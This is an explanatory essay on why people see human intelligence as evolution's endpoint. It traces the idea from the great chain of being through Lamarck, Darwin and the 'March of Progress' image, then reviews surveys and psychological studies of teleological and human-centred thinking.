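# Why people treat human intelligence as the endpoint of evolution

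## What does it mean to call human intelligence the endpoint of evolution, and where does the idea come from?

"If evolution is true, why are there still apes?" is a familiar objection to the theory of evolution. Herschel Walker, a former American football star, put a version of it to a church audience in 2022 while he was running for the US Senate. The question assumes that living things climb a single ladder, and that when apes became humans by reaching the next rung, they should have left the old one empty. Many people who accept evolution also think of the history of life as a climb, from fish to reptiles to mammals to apes, ending with human intelligence.

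The biologist Alexander Werth discusses Walker's question in SAPIENS's *The Problems of Evolution as a "March of Progress"*. He thinks the view of evolution as a ladder is nearly universal in industrialised countries, though he gives no figures, and he sees traces of it in biology lessons. For instance, teachers present the frog's incompletely divided heart as a stage on the way to the fully divided heart of a mammal, even though the incomplete division is useful to the frog. Unlike a mammal, a frog resting under water can send blood away from its lungs to its skin, where the blood picks up oxygen.

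### Natural selection and the branching tree

Offspring resemble their parents, but errors in copying DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction make individuals slightly different from one another. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. In natural selection, a variant that helps its bearers leave more offspring becomes more common in the next generation, and after many generations nearly the whole population may carry it. Natural selection can't favor a variant for being useful later, and what counts as an advantage depends on where the animal lives. Eyes are useless in dark caves and take energy to grow, so several kinds of cave fish have become blind.

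Adam Neiblum's 2025 essay *Evolution or Progress?* contrasts evolution with the everyday idea of progress. Progress needs a goal, a gap between the goal and the present, and movement to close that gap. For example, a country that wants everyone to read makes progress by building schools. Natural selection has no such goal. Neiblum uses the example of whales, whose distant ancestors were fish. Later ancestors walked on land, and more recent ones returned to the sea and lost their hind legs. Calling the move onto land an advance and the return to the sea a retreat requires a standard that natural selection doesn't provide.

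The other half of the theory is common descent. Suppose a river changes course and divides a population of animals. The two groups no longer interbreed, each collects its own changes, and in time they become separate species. All living things descend from a single microbe-like ancestor through roughly four billion years of such splits. Their lineages form a tree, with living species as the leaves. Every one of these species has been evolving from that ancestor for the same length of time, so a chimpanzee is no less evolved than a person.

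That answers Walker's question about why apes still exist. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a shared ancestor, which SAPIENS dates to between 7 and 13 million years ago, and the two lines have evolved separately since. Humans did not descend from any ape alive today, so the survival of apes is consistent with human evolution.

### Aim, rank and ceiling

Calling human intelligence the endpoint of evolution can mean at least three things. It can mean that evolution was heading towards humans (the aim claim), that humans are its highest product (the rank claim), or that nothing much more intelligent than humans will or can exist (the ceiling claim). All three involve intelligence because it is the trait people normally use to rank humans against other species.

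People often hold the three claims together, but none of them entails the others. A religious believer, for example, could hold only the aim claim. She might think that God steered evolution towards humans so that somebody would look after the other creatures, but deny that caretakers are higher than what they care for and believe in angels far more intelligent than any human.

Charles Darwin is a fair example of someone who held only the rank claim. He considered humans higher than the barnacles he spent years studying, but he didn't think the appearance of humans was inevitable, and he expected minds to keep improving.

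Someone can hold the ceiling claim without believing that evolution has an aim or that whole species can be ranked. An engineer might think it silly to rank a bat against a person, since they are good at different things, and still conclude that energy use and signal speed prevent any thinking system, living or built, from doing much better than a human brain. He may be wrong, but the fact that evolution branches like a tree would not show that he is.

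Natural selection works without an aim. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues on biological grounds that evolution aimed at human intelligence, though a believer can still say that God foresaw the outcome. The lack of an aim has little bearing on the separate claim that nothing could be more intelligent than humans, because an aimless process could have produced the most intelligent thing possible or stopped far short of it.

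### A ladder with humans in the middle

The ranking is much older than the theory of evolution. Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, put animals above plants because animals can sense and move. Among animals, he put those that bear live young above those that lay eggs, and those with blood above those without. He did not think the lower kinds had turned into the higher ones.

Medieval thinkers in the Christian and Islamic worlds combined this ranking with ideas from Plato and his later followers to form the great chain of being, or *scala naturae*. It ran from minerals through plants, animals and humans to the angels and God. Each link had the powers of those below it and something more. Plants could grow, animals could also feel, and humans also had a rational soul.

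In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), still the classic study of the chain, the American historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy identified two principles behind it. The first, plenitude, is that an infinite God would have created everything that could exist. The second, continuity, is that neighbouring links differ only slightly and the chain has no gaps. Together they made extinction very hard to accept, because the loss of a species would break the chain. They also shaped what naturalists expected to find. Riley Black, in Scientific American's *Breaking our link to the "March of Progress"* (2010), describes how European scholars who learned of the great apes fitted them into the space between monkeys and humans.

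This scheme placed humans in the middle, below the angels. Alexander Pope, in his *Essay on Man* of 1733–4, put them on an "isthmus of a middle state", half beast and half spirit. The chain therefore did not treat human intelligence as a ceiling, since it included many minds greater than ours, and as a fixed order it was not heading anywhere. Something close to the idea that humans were the aim came from a different part of Christian teaching, the belief that God made the world chiefly with humankind in mind. Humans reached the top only when naturalists set the angels aside and kept the lower half of the chain. Writers also used that half to rank human races, with white people highest, which the historian William Bynum criticised Lovejoy for missing.

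### How the ladder became a history

In the later eighteenth century some naturalists began to treat the chain as a sequence of events. Lovejoy said that they "temporalized" it. In the 1760s the French philosopher Jean-Baptiste Robinet proposed that God had made the seeds of all creatures at the beginning and that these developed one after another over immense ages, the simplest first and the human seed late. The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet had drawn up a chain that ran from humans down through the other vertebrates to slugs, and eventually to moulds and minerals. In 1769 he suggested that catastrophes periodically wipe out life on earth, and that after each one every creature rises again one step higher. Humans were not the end of this progression, since after the next catastrophe they would move to a better abode and the apes would have their own Newton.

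Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, professor at the natural history museum in Paris, argued in his *Philosophie zoologique* of 1809 that natural forces, including electricity, continually produce very simple living things from lifeless matter. In his theory, the same forces also work inside the body and make each line of descent more complex over the generations. Every line climbs roughly the same scale, though adapting to local conditions sometimes diverts it. The historian of science Peter Bowler compares this to an escalator. The line that got on first has produced humans, and simpler animals, including modern apes, belong to separate lines that got on later and are still climbing.

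Lamarck had an answer to Walker's question, which was that there are still apes because their line started later than ours. The question is awkward only for someone who keeps Lamarck's single scale but forgets his idea that new lines keep starting at the bottom.

Fossils then seemed to confirm the sequence. By the 1840s geologists had found fish in older rocks, reptiles above them and mammals above those, and they knew of no human fossils, so it looked as though humans had come last. The Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz stated the aim claim especially clearly in 1842, when he told an audience in Neuchâtel that "the object and the term of creation is man". He rejected evolution all his life and thought God had created each set of animals separately, according to a plan that pointed to humans from the first fish onwards.

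By then most naturalists knew that living things would not fit on one line. In his history, Bowler explains how the ladder survived this discovery. Naturalists drew trees, but they gave each tree a trunk with humans at the top and made everything else a side branch. Heinrich Georg Bronn, a German palaeontologist, published a tree of this sort in 1858. The choice of trunk was circular, since naturalists treated the line to humans as the main one only because they had already decided that humans were highest. The same method could put any other species at the top. The Edinburgh anatomist Robert Edmond Grant used similar reasoning to arrange the sponges.

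### Darwin in two minds

The only illustration in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) is a diagram of branching lines with no trunk. Darwin also wrote himself a reminder never to use the words "higher" or "lower", but he did not follow it. He wrote in the *Origin* that the inhabitants of each period had beaten their predecessors "in the race for life" and were to that extent higher in the scale of nature. Near the end of the book, he predicted that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection".

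Historians disagree about how much these passages prove. Robert Richards, who reads Darwin as closer to the older tradition, points to an early notebook in which Darwin considered the idea that man was the "one great object" of the world's history. Bowler replies that there is little sign Darwin ever took this idea seriously. On his reading, Darwin accepted that competition tends to produce improvement in the long run, in many lines at once and with frequent reversals, but gave the human line no special status. Bowler's reading seems to fit the evidence best, and it means that Darwin believed in a kind of progress but rejected the aim claim.

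Many of Darwin's readers missed the difference. Ernst Haeckel, who popularised evolution in Germany, drew a tree with humans at the top and listed twenty-two stages of human ancestry as a chain. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, made an exception for the human mind, which he attributed to a supernatural source. In 1911 he wrote that the universe existed for the development of life "culminating in man".

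Other biologists doubted that natural selection could explain evolution at all, and some turned to orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive makes organisms evolve in a fixed direction. Wilhelm Haacke coined the term in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it in 1898. Eimer had studied the colours of butterflies and thought he saw trends that selection could not explain because they gave the animals no advantage.

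Some supporters of orthogenesis, the theory that evolution follows a fixed direction, used it to present the claim that evolution has an aim as science. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin combined the theory with a spiritual force drawing life towards consciousness and what he called the Omega Point. But a fixed direction need not lead upwards, or to humans. The American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt believed that groups of animals age as individuals do, and that ammonites, an extinct group of shelled sea creatures, had followed a fixed course from maturity to degeneration and extinction. Applied to humans, his theory implied that we would also degenerate and die out.

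Biologists gave up the theory in the mid-twentieth century, after they combined genetics with natural selection and could explain long-term trends without an inner drive. George Gaylord Simpson, a palaeontologist who took part in that work, mocked the drive in 1953 as "the mysterious inner force".

### Progress in society and progress in nature

In *Monad to Man* (1996), the philosopher Michael Ruse asked why the idea of progress persisted among professional evolutionary biologists. He argued that they brought it into biology from their beliefs about society. In the nineteenth century, the belief that human effort was improving knowledge and society became a kind of faith, and people who held it read the same pattern into the history of life. They could then cite nature as proof that reform was right. Ruse added that observation cannot establish what is better, so talk of progress made evolutionary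 biology look unprofessional and gave biologists a reason to be embarrassed by it. He still expected the idea to persist, because scientists see their own field advancing and easily come to see living things the same way.

Some writers connected progress in nature with progress in society. Robert Chambers, the Edinburgh publisher who anonymously released the evolutionary bestseller *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* in 1844, wanted political reform. He argued that progress was a law of nature and that politics could only help it along. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, used one mechanism to explain how both animals and societies improved.

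Lamarck fits Ruse's thesis less well. He proposed the most thorough theory of evolutionary ascent, yet according to Bowler he does not seem to have shared his contemporaries' social optimism. In a review, the philosopher Ron Amundson agreed that Ruse had shown a close link between evolution and progress, but he questioned whether embarrassment had shaped the science and whether the anatomist Richard Owen believed in social progress. Ruse's thesis is probably best at explaining why people began to see the ladder of beings as an evolutionary ascent when they did. It cannot explain why humans were near the top, since Aristotle and the medieval theologians had placed them there long before anyone expected society to improve.

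### The March of Progress

The best-known version of the ladder is the picture now called the March of Progress, a line of walking figures from a small ape on the left to a tall man on the right. It dates from 1965, well after biologists had dropped orthogenesis. Rudolph Zallinger painted it for *Early Man*, a Time-Life book by the anthropologist F. Clark Howell, under the title "The Road to Homo Sapiens". Conniff and Giller, in *Iconic. Almost by accident*, describe a foldout with fifteen figures that showed only six when closed, and the shorter version is the one people copied.

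Zallinger did not intend a straight line of descent. His daughter told Conniff and Giller that he had drawn the figures separately and objected to the layout because a continuous series would misrepresent how evolution happened. The popular science site IFLScience reports that he offered other arrangements, which were rejected. In *The Dissent Hidden in an Iconic Scientific Image*, Gowan Dawson (2024) showed that a scientific adviser, the palaeontologist Elwyn Simons, had recommended the line, using papers that became available after Simons died in 2016. Simons took the format from drawings that Helen Ziska had made at the American Museum of Natural History decades earlier.

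These drew on the frontispiece of Thomas Henry Huxley's *Man's Place in Nature* (1863), a row of skeletons from gibbon to human. The row shows only living species, so none is the ancestor of the next. Huxley's artist, Benjamin Waterhouse Hawkins, opposed evolution, and Dawson argues that he drew the gorilla tottering on the sides of its feet to suggest that it was not evolving into anything else.

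The text of *Early Man* was more careful than the picture, though not consistently. Howell and his editors labelled the second figure an ancestor of the chimpanzee, the fourth "a likely side branch on man's family tree" and the seventh an evolutionary dead end. Coloured bars above the figures showed that several of the species lived at the same time. Yet the caption began with a question about the stages of "man's long march". James Elwick notes in *Dawson, Gowan, Monkey to Man* (British Society for Literature and Science, 2025), a review of Dawson's book on the image, that the drawing also changed the figures' proportions, making the later humans larger than the other primates, so that the row rises steadily from left to right. Howell later conceded that "the graphic overwhelmed the text".

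Another reviewer, the historian Jim Endersby, concludes from Dawson's research in *Picturing evolution* (2025) that the usual complaints about the image, that it is misleading, outdated and racist, are oversimplified or wrong. This is a fair judgement of Zallinger, but a weaker defence of the picture as most people know it, because they have seen the six figures and never read the captions. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who spent much of his career arguing against the idea of evolutionary progress, found the picture on the covers of foreign editions of one of his own books.

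The fossils look quite different from a single line of ancestors. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* were long taken for successive stages of human ancestry, but Black, in Scientific American, cites finds from Ileret in Kenya, announced in 2007, which showed that the two had overlapped for several hundred thousand years. Neanderthals, who would stand a place or two behind modern humans in such a line, had larger brains than ours on average. In Nautilus' *Why It Might Be Time to Rethink the Human Family Tree* (2026), the anthropologist Ian Towle calls the family tree "long and tangled" and its current classification a mess.

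Zallinger's row of figures ends with a modern man and nothing after him. Viewers can conclude from it that evolution has a direction, that the direction is upward, and that evolution is now complete. Cartoonists have challenged the idea that it is complete by adding a drinker with a pint of Guinness, a fast-food customer who turns into a pig, and a procession of robots, but nearly all of them have kept the figures in a single line.

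## How many people believe it?

A few researchers have surveyed people using statements about progress and rank, and the results depend heavily on the wording. Werth's remark in SAPIENS that the ladder view is nearly universal was a teacher's impression, and the fame of the March of Progress doesn't show how many people believe what it depicts.

Most questionnaires on evolution test whether people understand natural selection, with items such as "A species evolves because individuals need to". A study of Zimbabwean university students, *Racial misconceptions of the theory of evolution predict opposition to the theory*, cites earlier work that found misunderstandings among the general public, high-school students, medical students and science teachers. Misunderstanding is clearly common, but someone can be wrong about how giraffes got their long necks without having any view on where humans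 stand. Only a handful of surveys therefore bear directly on the aim and rank claims.

### More evolved, but not superior

The most detailed of these surveys comes from Tromsø, a university town in northern Norway. Wernström, Paynter, Hagevi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward the theory of evolution and its misconceptions in Tromsø*, asked 307 people how much they agreed with 22 statements. Six were accurate, and the other sixteen presented evolution as goal-directed or nature as a hierarchy.

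More than three quarters of respondents fully agreed with two statements about evolution as the best explanation for the development of life. More than half agreed, fully or somewhat, that humans are "more highly evolved than worms". But more than half fully disagreed with a statement about what the researchers call the "supposed superiority of humans".

Both groups were majorities, so some people must have given both answers. The totals don't show how many, and the overlap may be modest, because respondents who accepted one misconception tended to accept others.

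The two answers also conflict less than they seem to. A biologist would reject the statement about worms because worms have been evolving for as long as we have. But in everyday speech, "more highly evolved" can just mean more complex or more intelligent, and a human brain is certainly more complex than a worm's. "Superior" sounds more like a claim to be worth more, or to be entitled to rule. So the answer about worms is good evidence that people rank species by complexity, but weaker evidence that they hold the full rank claim. The statement also compares humans only with worms, so someone could agree with it and still put chimpanzees or whales level with humans.

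Other answers suggest that people rank nonhuman animals too. More than half of respondents agreed with one of two statements that described sharks and crocodiles as ancient, primitive or "living fossils". More than a quarter agreed that mammals are the dominant organisms on Earth, although biologists have no agreed definition of dominance.

Respondents could also describe evolution in their own words. One attributed it to the desire of organisms "to always be better than they are now". Another believed that God had created humans because they are "so incredibly much more advanced than any other species". This respondent ranks humans highest but denies that they evolved. People with this view don't hold the rank claim as this report defines it, though they also picture a ladder with humans at the top.

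The percentages come from a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. Wernström and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, posters, newsletters and public events, and reached about 0.4% of the municipality's population. They also approached university students in person, which probably made the misconceptions look rarer than they are, since respondents with a university education or a link to biology were less inclined to accept them. But people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, and 16 of the 22 statements were wrong, which could have made the misconceptions look more common. One respondent complained that the questionnaire put too much emphasis on hierarchy. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

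### "The final and best result"

In February 2013, a questionnaire at a public Darwin Day conference in Rome on evolution and religion included a blunter statement. 124 people in the audience marked eight statements as true or false, or said they didn't know. Five of the statements are relevant here.

| Statement | True | False | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution is still happening | 100% | 0% | 0% |
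| Humans and chimps share a common ancestor | 85.5% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Natural selection involves organisms striving to adapt | 48.4% | 46.8% | 4.8% |
| Evolution results in progress | 28.2% | 59.7% | 12.1% |
| Humans are the final and best result of evolution | 10.5% | 76.6% | 12.9% |

Only 13 people called humans the final and best result of evolution, while 35 said that evolution results in progress. So at least 22 people believed that evolution results in progress but did not describe humans that way.

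"Final and best" makes two claims, so anyone who thinks humans are the best result so far, but not the last, should mark the statement false. The 10.5% is therefore a low estimate of how many in the audience thought humans were evolution's best result. All 13 people who called humans its final result nevertheless agreed, like everyone else in the room, that evolution is still happening. Perhaps they thought other species would go on changing without overtaking us, or perhaps they paid more attention to "best" than to "final".

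This audience had chosen to spend part of a Saturday at a conference about evolution, and nearly a third came from schools and universities. The general public would probably endorse the statement more often than they did.

In both towns, more people accepted a statement that suggests a ranking than one that puts humans at the top. Some of them probably meant the milder statement in a mild sense, as with the worms. Others may rank species out of habit and object only when they see the conclusion written down, because it sounds arrogant or they recognise it as the wrong answer in a biology test. Neither survey can separate these explanations. Counting only people who say outright that humans are at the top would miss many who think of life as a scale.

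An American poll asked about the opposite view. In the Discovery Institute's *New Poll Reveals Evolution's Corrosive Impact on Beliefs about Human Uniqueness* (2016), 43% of more than 3,400 adults agreed that evolution shows all living things to be equally important, and 45% agreed that it shows humans are not fundamentally different from other animals.

The institute promotes intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer, and it presented these figures as evidence of damage done by evolutionary theory. The figures are weak evidence of how many Americans think humans are the highest product of evolution. People who reject evolution have an obvious reason not to agree that evolution "shows" anything, and so do people who accept it but think importance is a moral question that biology can't settle. The poll does suggest that a large minority of Americans see evolution as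 a reason to give up the idea that humans are special, which is the opposite of seeing it as a ladder with humans at the top.

### Was evolution heading for us?

People who believe evolution has a purpose are easier to find than people who believe humans were that purpose. In *STEM and Non-STEM Misconceptions About Evolution*, only 5.4% of 547 undergraduates correctly marked as false the statement that evolution involves "individuals changing in order to adapt to their environment". The statement is false because populations evolve, not individuals.

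Some of this remarkably high failure rate may come from the wording. The sentence sounds like a textbook, and a student could easily skim past the word "individuals". In Rome, 59.7% rejected the equivalent statement, that evolution is the gradual transformation of single individuals, but that audience was older and had a special interest in the subject. Even taken at face value, the answers show only that students see a purpose in each adaptation, not that they see one in evolution as a whole. Someone who thinks cave fish lost their eyes in order to save energy makes this mistake, but need not think evolution was heading towards humans.

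Students often think about evolution in an anthropocentric way without claiming that humans were its goal. When American instructors sorted the misconceptions in their students' written definitions of evolution, they counted 26 cases in which the definition covered only humans, such as "The scientific theory that we evolved from microorganisms", but only seven cases of progress or increasing complexity. The students who wrote only about humans seem to have treated human evolution as the part worth mentioning.

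Researchers directly asked high-school biology teachers in Uruguay, Brazil and Argentina whether they agreed that the emergence of *Homo sapiens* "was the aim of the evolution of living species". Very few did in any of the three countries. Biology teachers would be expected to be among the least likely to agree, so their answers are weak evidence of what their pupils or the wider public believe.

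Teachers are much more willing to accept a religious version of the idea. *The Origins of Humankind* (Quessada and Clément, 2011) reports a survey of 5,706 primary school, biology and national-language teachers in 14 countries in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. One answer they could choose was that evolutionary processes "governed by God" can explain human origins. In France and Algeria, 6% of teachers chose it, compared with 32% or more in Tunisia, Burkina Faso, Portugal, Finland and Romania, and 43% in Cyprus.

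The figures for France and Algeria are low for opposite reasons. Only 2% of French teachers were certain that God created humankind, so most of the rest accepted evolution alone. In Algeria, as in Morocco, Senegal, Lebanon and Tunisia, between 62% and 92% of teachers chose the creationist option. In a 2017 national poll in the United States, 38% of adults said that humans evolved with divine guidance, and 19% accepted evolution without it.

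Someone who believes that God governed the process that produced humans may naturally conclude that he meant it to produce them, but could also think that God governs everything that happens and had no special interest in our species. So these figures are a rough upper limit on how common the religious form of the aim claim is among people who accept evolution. They leave out anyone who thinks that nature was heading towards humans without God's involvement.

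A later survey from the same research programme covered attitudes to chance, because a process that depends on luck is hard to picture as heading towards a goal. In *Chance and Determinism in Evolution*, Clément analysed responses from 8,078 teachers in 21 countries, including Brazil, Cameroon, Lebanon and Australia. In eight of the countries, between 40% and 61% of the biology teachers thought chance was unimportant in the evolution of species. Biology teachers were much more likely to accept natural selection. In 13 countries, fewer than 5% of them gave it little or no importance.

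General confusion about probability doesn't seem to be the cause. The teachers also judged whether a couple with two daughters was more likely to have a boy next. In every country, more than three quarters of the biology teachers correctly rejected this idea. Clément concludes that teachers find chance harder to accept when the subject is evolution.

This may well reflect a feeling that the history of life can't have been an accident, but it could also reflect religious belief, since many of these teachers believed that God plays an important part in evolution. A teacher could also play down chance for a scientific reason, because natural selection is the part of evolution that isn't random.

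Surveys of this kind provide almost no evidence about how many people believe the ceiling claim. None of the statements quoted here is about whether anything more intelligent than humans could exist. The closest wording in any of the surveys is the word "final" in the Rome questionnaire.

### What textbooks and biologists write

Quessada and Clément also examined 50 diagrams of evolution, all of which included *Homo sapiens*, in 18 science textbooks from nine countries. Humans generally stood at the top or the end. No diagram used a woman alone to represent the species, and only two showed a couple. Every human figure had white skin, including a man in a suit in a Senegalese textbook.

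Quessada and Clément interpret where humans are placed as a sign of a goal-directed view of evolution. This is fair for a diagram of all animal life that ends with a man. It's less convincing for a timeline of human ancestry, which has to end with living humans just as a timeline of horse ancestry has to end with living horses. Showing only white men is harder to excuse, because the subject didn't require it.

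Even some professional biologists write as though life formed a ladder. Two biologists at the University of Padua searched 67,413 papers, published between 2005 and 2010 in 16 leading journals, for phrases such as "lower vertebrates" and "higher primates", and found them in 1,287 papers, or 1.91%. The rate was higher in some journals devoted to evolution, reaching 6.14% in *Molecular Biology and Evolution*. One likely reason is that papers in these journals often compare species, while much of biology concentrates on a few laboratory organisms, so an author has little occasion to call anything higher or lower.

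For that reason, and because the search left out words like "primitive" and "advanced", 1.91% probably understates how often biologists use this language when they have the chance. But it overstates how often they rank animals below humans, because a large share of the cases came from botany. "Higher plants" is a conventional name for plants with internal vessels that carry water, as opposed to mosses and algae, and a botanist who uses it is at most ranking plants against each other. Zoologists who studied mammals, especially primates, were more likely to use the language than those who studied other animals.

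Some biologists think the campaign against such vocabulary has gone too far. In *Is evolutionary biology becoming too politically correct?*, Diogo, Ziermann and Linde-Medina (2015) compared the muscles of all the major vertebrate groups. They found no ladder and no general trend towards complexity that culminates in humans, but they defended two technical terms that critics regard as relics of the ladder. A "phylogenetically basal" group split off early from the rest of its part of the evolutionary tree, and an "anatomically plesiomorphic" group has kept many of its ancestors' physical features. The paper's examples include lemurs among the primates, and salamanders and their relatives among the four-limbed vertebrates.

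The Padua biologists object to both "basal" and "anatomically plesiomorphic". They point out that when a lineage splits, the two branches are the same age, so neither is more basal than the other, and that every species mixes ancestral features with newer ones. This seems right about "basal", which is usually applied to whichever branch has fewer species or interests the author less. "Anatomically plesiomorphic" is easier to defend, because it is limited to anatomy and anyone can check it by comparing muscles. But neither term means the same as "lower", so this defence doesn't cover most of the language that the Padua search counted.

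Someone's use of words that suggest an evolutionary ladder is a poor guide to whether they believe in one. Diogo and colleagues, for example, want to keep such words but explicitly reject the ladder.

A biologist may write "lower vertebrates" out of habit, long after rejecting the idea of an evolutionary ladder, but a student who has never heard the arguments against the ladder may take the phrase literally. Wernström and colleagues, who are biologists, recall hearing a student say that "jellyfish are lower than crustaceans". They suspect that casual phrases from teachers and the media help keep people believing in the ladder, although their survey didn't test this.

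## Which intuitions about nature put humans at its centre?

Phrases like "lower vertebrates" probably last partly because the idea behind them doesn't seem strange. Psychologists have studied three habits of thought that could make it feel natural. People like to explain things in nature by a purpose, they find the purpose more convincing when it serves humans, and they sometimes understand other living things by comparing them with humans. Very little of this research mentions evolution leading to humans, so its connection with the aim and rank claims is mostly indirect.

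### What are clouds for?

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the purpose it serves, and many such explanations are good. Pens exist for writing because people make them for writing. "Birds have wings in order to fly" is also fair, since wings became common because flying helped winged animals leave more offspring. But "it rains so that plants can grow" doesn't explain why it rains, because clouds don't leave offspring and meteorology can explain them without a maker.

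Young children assign purposes to more of nature than adults do. In experiments published from the 1990s on, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that they describe rocks as being for sitting on and mountains as being for climbing. In a typical task, a child hears about an animal whose home has many rainclouds and says whether the clouds are there because cold and warm air rubbed together in the sky or because the animal needs water to live. Children of primary-school age tend to choose the animal's need for water. Adults accept that eyes are for seeing, but they typically reject the statement that tigers are for going in the zoo.

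Kelemen traces the habit of seeing purpose in nature to the way children understand people. They learn very early that people act for reasons and make objects for particular uses, and she thinks they extend this to nature, so that a mountain, like a tool, seems to exist for a purpose. She calls the habit "promiscuous teleology". On her account, adults never lose it, but education gives them other explanations and they learn to suppress the ones based on purpose.

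Results from two groups of adults seem to support her. People with little formal schooling accept more explanations of this kind than highly educated people do, and people with Alzheimer's disease accept more than healthy people of the same age. But a simpler reading of both results is that someone who never learned how clouds form, or has forgotten, may choose the animal's thirst because it is the only reason offered that makes sense to them.

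### Answering in a hurry

If educated adults do suppress a belief in purpose, asking them about it won't reveal it. Kelemen's solution was to give them too little time to think. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), she, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physicists, chemists and geologists at top American universities to mark a long list of sentences true or false. Some could take as long as they liked, and the others had 3.2 seconds per sentence.

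The test sentences gave a false purpose for something in nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The rest were controls that were plainly true or false. If hurry only makes people careless, they should make more mistakes on both kinds of sentence. If it stops them from holding back a belief in purpose, the extra mistakes should come mainly on the test sentences.

Scientists with no time limit accepted 15% of the purpose sentences. Time pressure raised their acceptance by 14 percentage points but their mistakes on the controls by only 3. In a second study, the scientists did no better than humanities scholars. Long education seems to reduce this kind of thinking, and a scientific career seems to reduce it little further.

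All these participants worked in a country with a long Christian tradition, which might have taught them to look for purposes in nature. In *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Mandarin with 105 students in Beijing, whose belief in gods averaged 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Time pressure raised acceptance of the purpose sentences by 14 points and mistakes on the controls by 6.

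Rottman and colleagues conclude that the habit may be universal, but their evidence is mixed. The difference between 14 and 6 was only just statistically significant, and they mention an earlier, unpublished attempt to reproduce the effect that failed. The Beijing students also accepted fewer purpose sentences overall than Western students had, which suggests that culture matters as well. If rejecting false purposes requires suppressing an automatic response, students who are better at suppressing such responses should also be better at rejecting false purposes. The students who did best on a standard test of this ability, which involves naming the colours of printed words, were no better at it, though one test of this kind is a narrow measure.

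### Problems with the timed test

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia later ran the timed test twice, with 273 people online and then with 250 psychology students. Their raw results were much the same as Kelemen's, but they came to a very different conclusion. The table shows the share of sentences people accepted in each condition.

| | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| False purposes in nature, online participants | 38% | 55% |
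| Other false sentences, online participants | 5% | 14% |
| False purposes in nature, students | 39% | 60% |
| Other false sentences, students | 5% | 15% |

Hurry raised acceptance of the purpose sentences by more percentage points, but the proportional rise was larger for the other false sentences. Acceptance of those roughly tripled, while acceptance of the purpose sentences rose by about half. The Australian researchers also compared each change with how widely individuals differed on that kind of sentence, and in both studies hurry again had a larger effect on the other false sentences.

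They conclude that hurry makes people accept false statements of every sort. One of the false control statements was that people smoke in order to get lung cancer, and nobody would say that time pressure revealed a hidden belief in that. The problem was hard to see in earlier studies because they averaged the false controls with the true ones, which hurry affects less. Part of the cause may be yes-saying, the tendency of people whose minds are busy to agree with whatever they read. Yes-saying would produce extra mistakes on false sentences but hardly any on true ones, which is roughly what happened. Accuracy on the true sentences fell by about five points in the first study and about two in the second.

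The researchers also criticised the usual practice of excluding participants who get too many controls wrong or run out of time too often. This removed 62 people from the hurried group and 11 from the other in the online study, and 76 and 6 respectively among the students. Those who remained were better at resisting tempting wrong answers, as measured by trick questions such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. The exclusions meant that the two groups were no longer comparable, and they probably made the effect of hurry look smaller than it was, because people who fall for trick questions also accept more false purposes.

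In both studies, participants took no longer to reject a purpose than to accept one. Those with no time limit took between four and five seconds whichever answer they gave. Rejecting should have taken longer if people accept a purpose automatically and need effort to reject it. The researchers suggest that adults who know the physical explanation may find both it and the purpose-based explanation intuitive at once.

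The timed test therefore doesn't show that educated adults secretly believe in purposes. But claims about purpose still have a strong appeal. Even people with unlimited time accepted nearly four in ten of the false ones, compared with one in twenty of the other false claims.

### A tree as a bird sees it

People may also mean something more sensible by these statements than the psychologists assume. According to ojalehto, Waxman and Medin in *Teleological reasoning about nature*, someone who says that clouds are for giving animals water may be describing, from the animal's point of view, how living things depend on their surroundings. They need not think that anybody designed the clouds.

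The main example is a pine tree and a jay in the mountains of California. If asked whether the pines grow there because they are homes for birds, a Western scientist would say no, because pines grow from seeds. But to a jay, a pine is for nesting in. The birds also scatter the pines' seeds and eat insects that harm the trees, and pines do badly in places that birds have left. So the answer "yes" contains some accurate ecology.

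ojalehto and colleagues think their reading removes two puzzles in Kelemen's theory. Infants can already tell animals from manufactured objects, so it would be odd if schoolchildren confused them. Many Indigenous people with little Western schooling know far more about local plants and animals than most Western graduates do, so it would be odd if they were the ones who misunderstood nature. They also point out that the Alzheimer's patients who accepted more purposes were no more likely than healthy people to mention a creator.

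Rottman and colleagues used their Chinese results to argue against the relational reading, which holds that purpose statements express relationships. Chinese adults tend to pay more attention to relationships than Americans do, for instance by grouping a monkey with a banana rather than with a panda. If the relational reading were right, Chinese students should accept more purpose statements than American students, but they accepted fewer. This counts somewhat against the reading, though students in Beijing differ from American students in many other ways, including years of schooling in an officially atheist country.

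The relational reading seems most convincing for sentences about two living things that help each other. It is less helpful for another sentence on the list, "Germs mutate in order to become drug resistant", because there is no second creature whose point of view the speaker could be taking. Some people probably have the relational meaning in mind and others don't, and their true-or-false answers don't show which.

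This matters for the claim that evolution has an aim, because someone who thinks that nature works towards goals is already close to accepting it, while someone who means only that deer need rain is not. Even the sentences about evolution concern the purposes of particular living things, not of evolution as a whole, and humans hardly appear in them.

### Oxygen for people and oxygen for leopards

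Preston and Shin, in *Anthropocentric biases in teleological thinking*, tested whether people find claims about purpose more convincing when humans benefit. In their first study, 137 people marked sentences true or false. Half read sentences such as "Trees make oxygen so that people can breathe", and the other half read the same sentences with leopards or another animal in place of people. Participants accepted 45% of the sentences about humans and 20% of those about other animals. The gap was just as wide for sentences that named Earth in one version and another planet in the other.

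The sentences about leopards sound odd, and a reader may answer "false" because trees don't make oxygen for leopards in particular. They don't make it for people in particular either, and the fact that so few readers question "people" is already a sign of human-centred thinking. Still, "so that animals can breathe" would have been a fairer comparison, and it would have shown whether participants were favouring humans or only objecting to an arbitrary choice of species.

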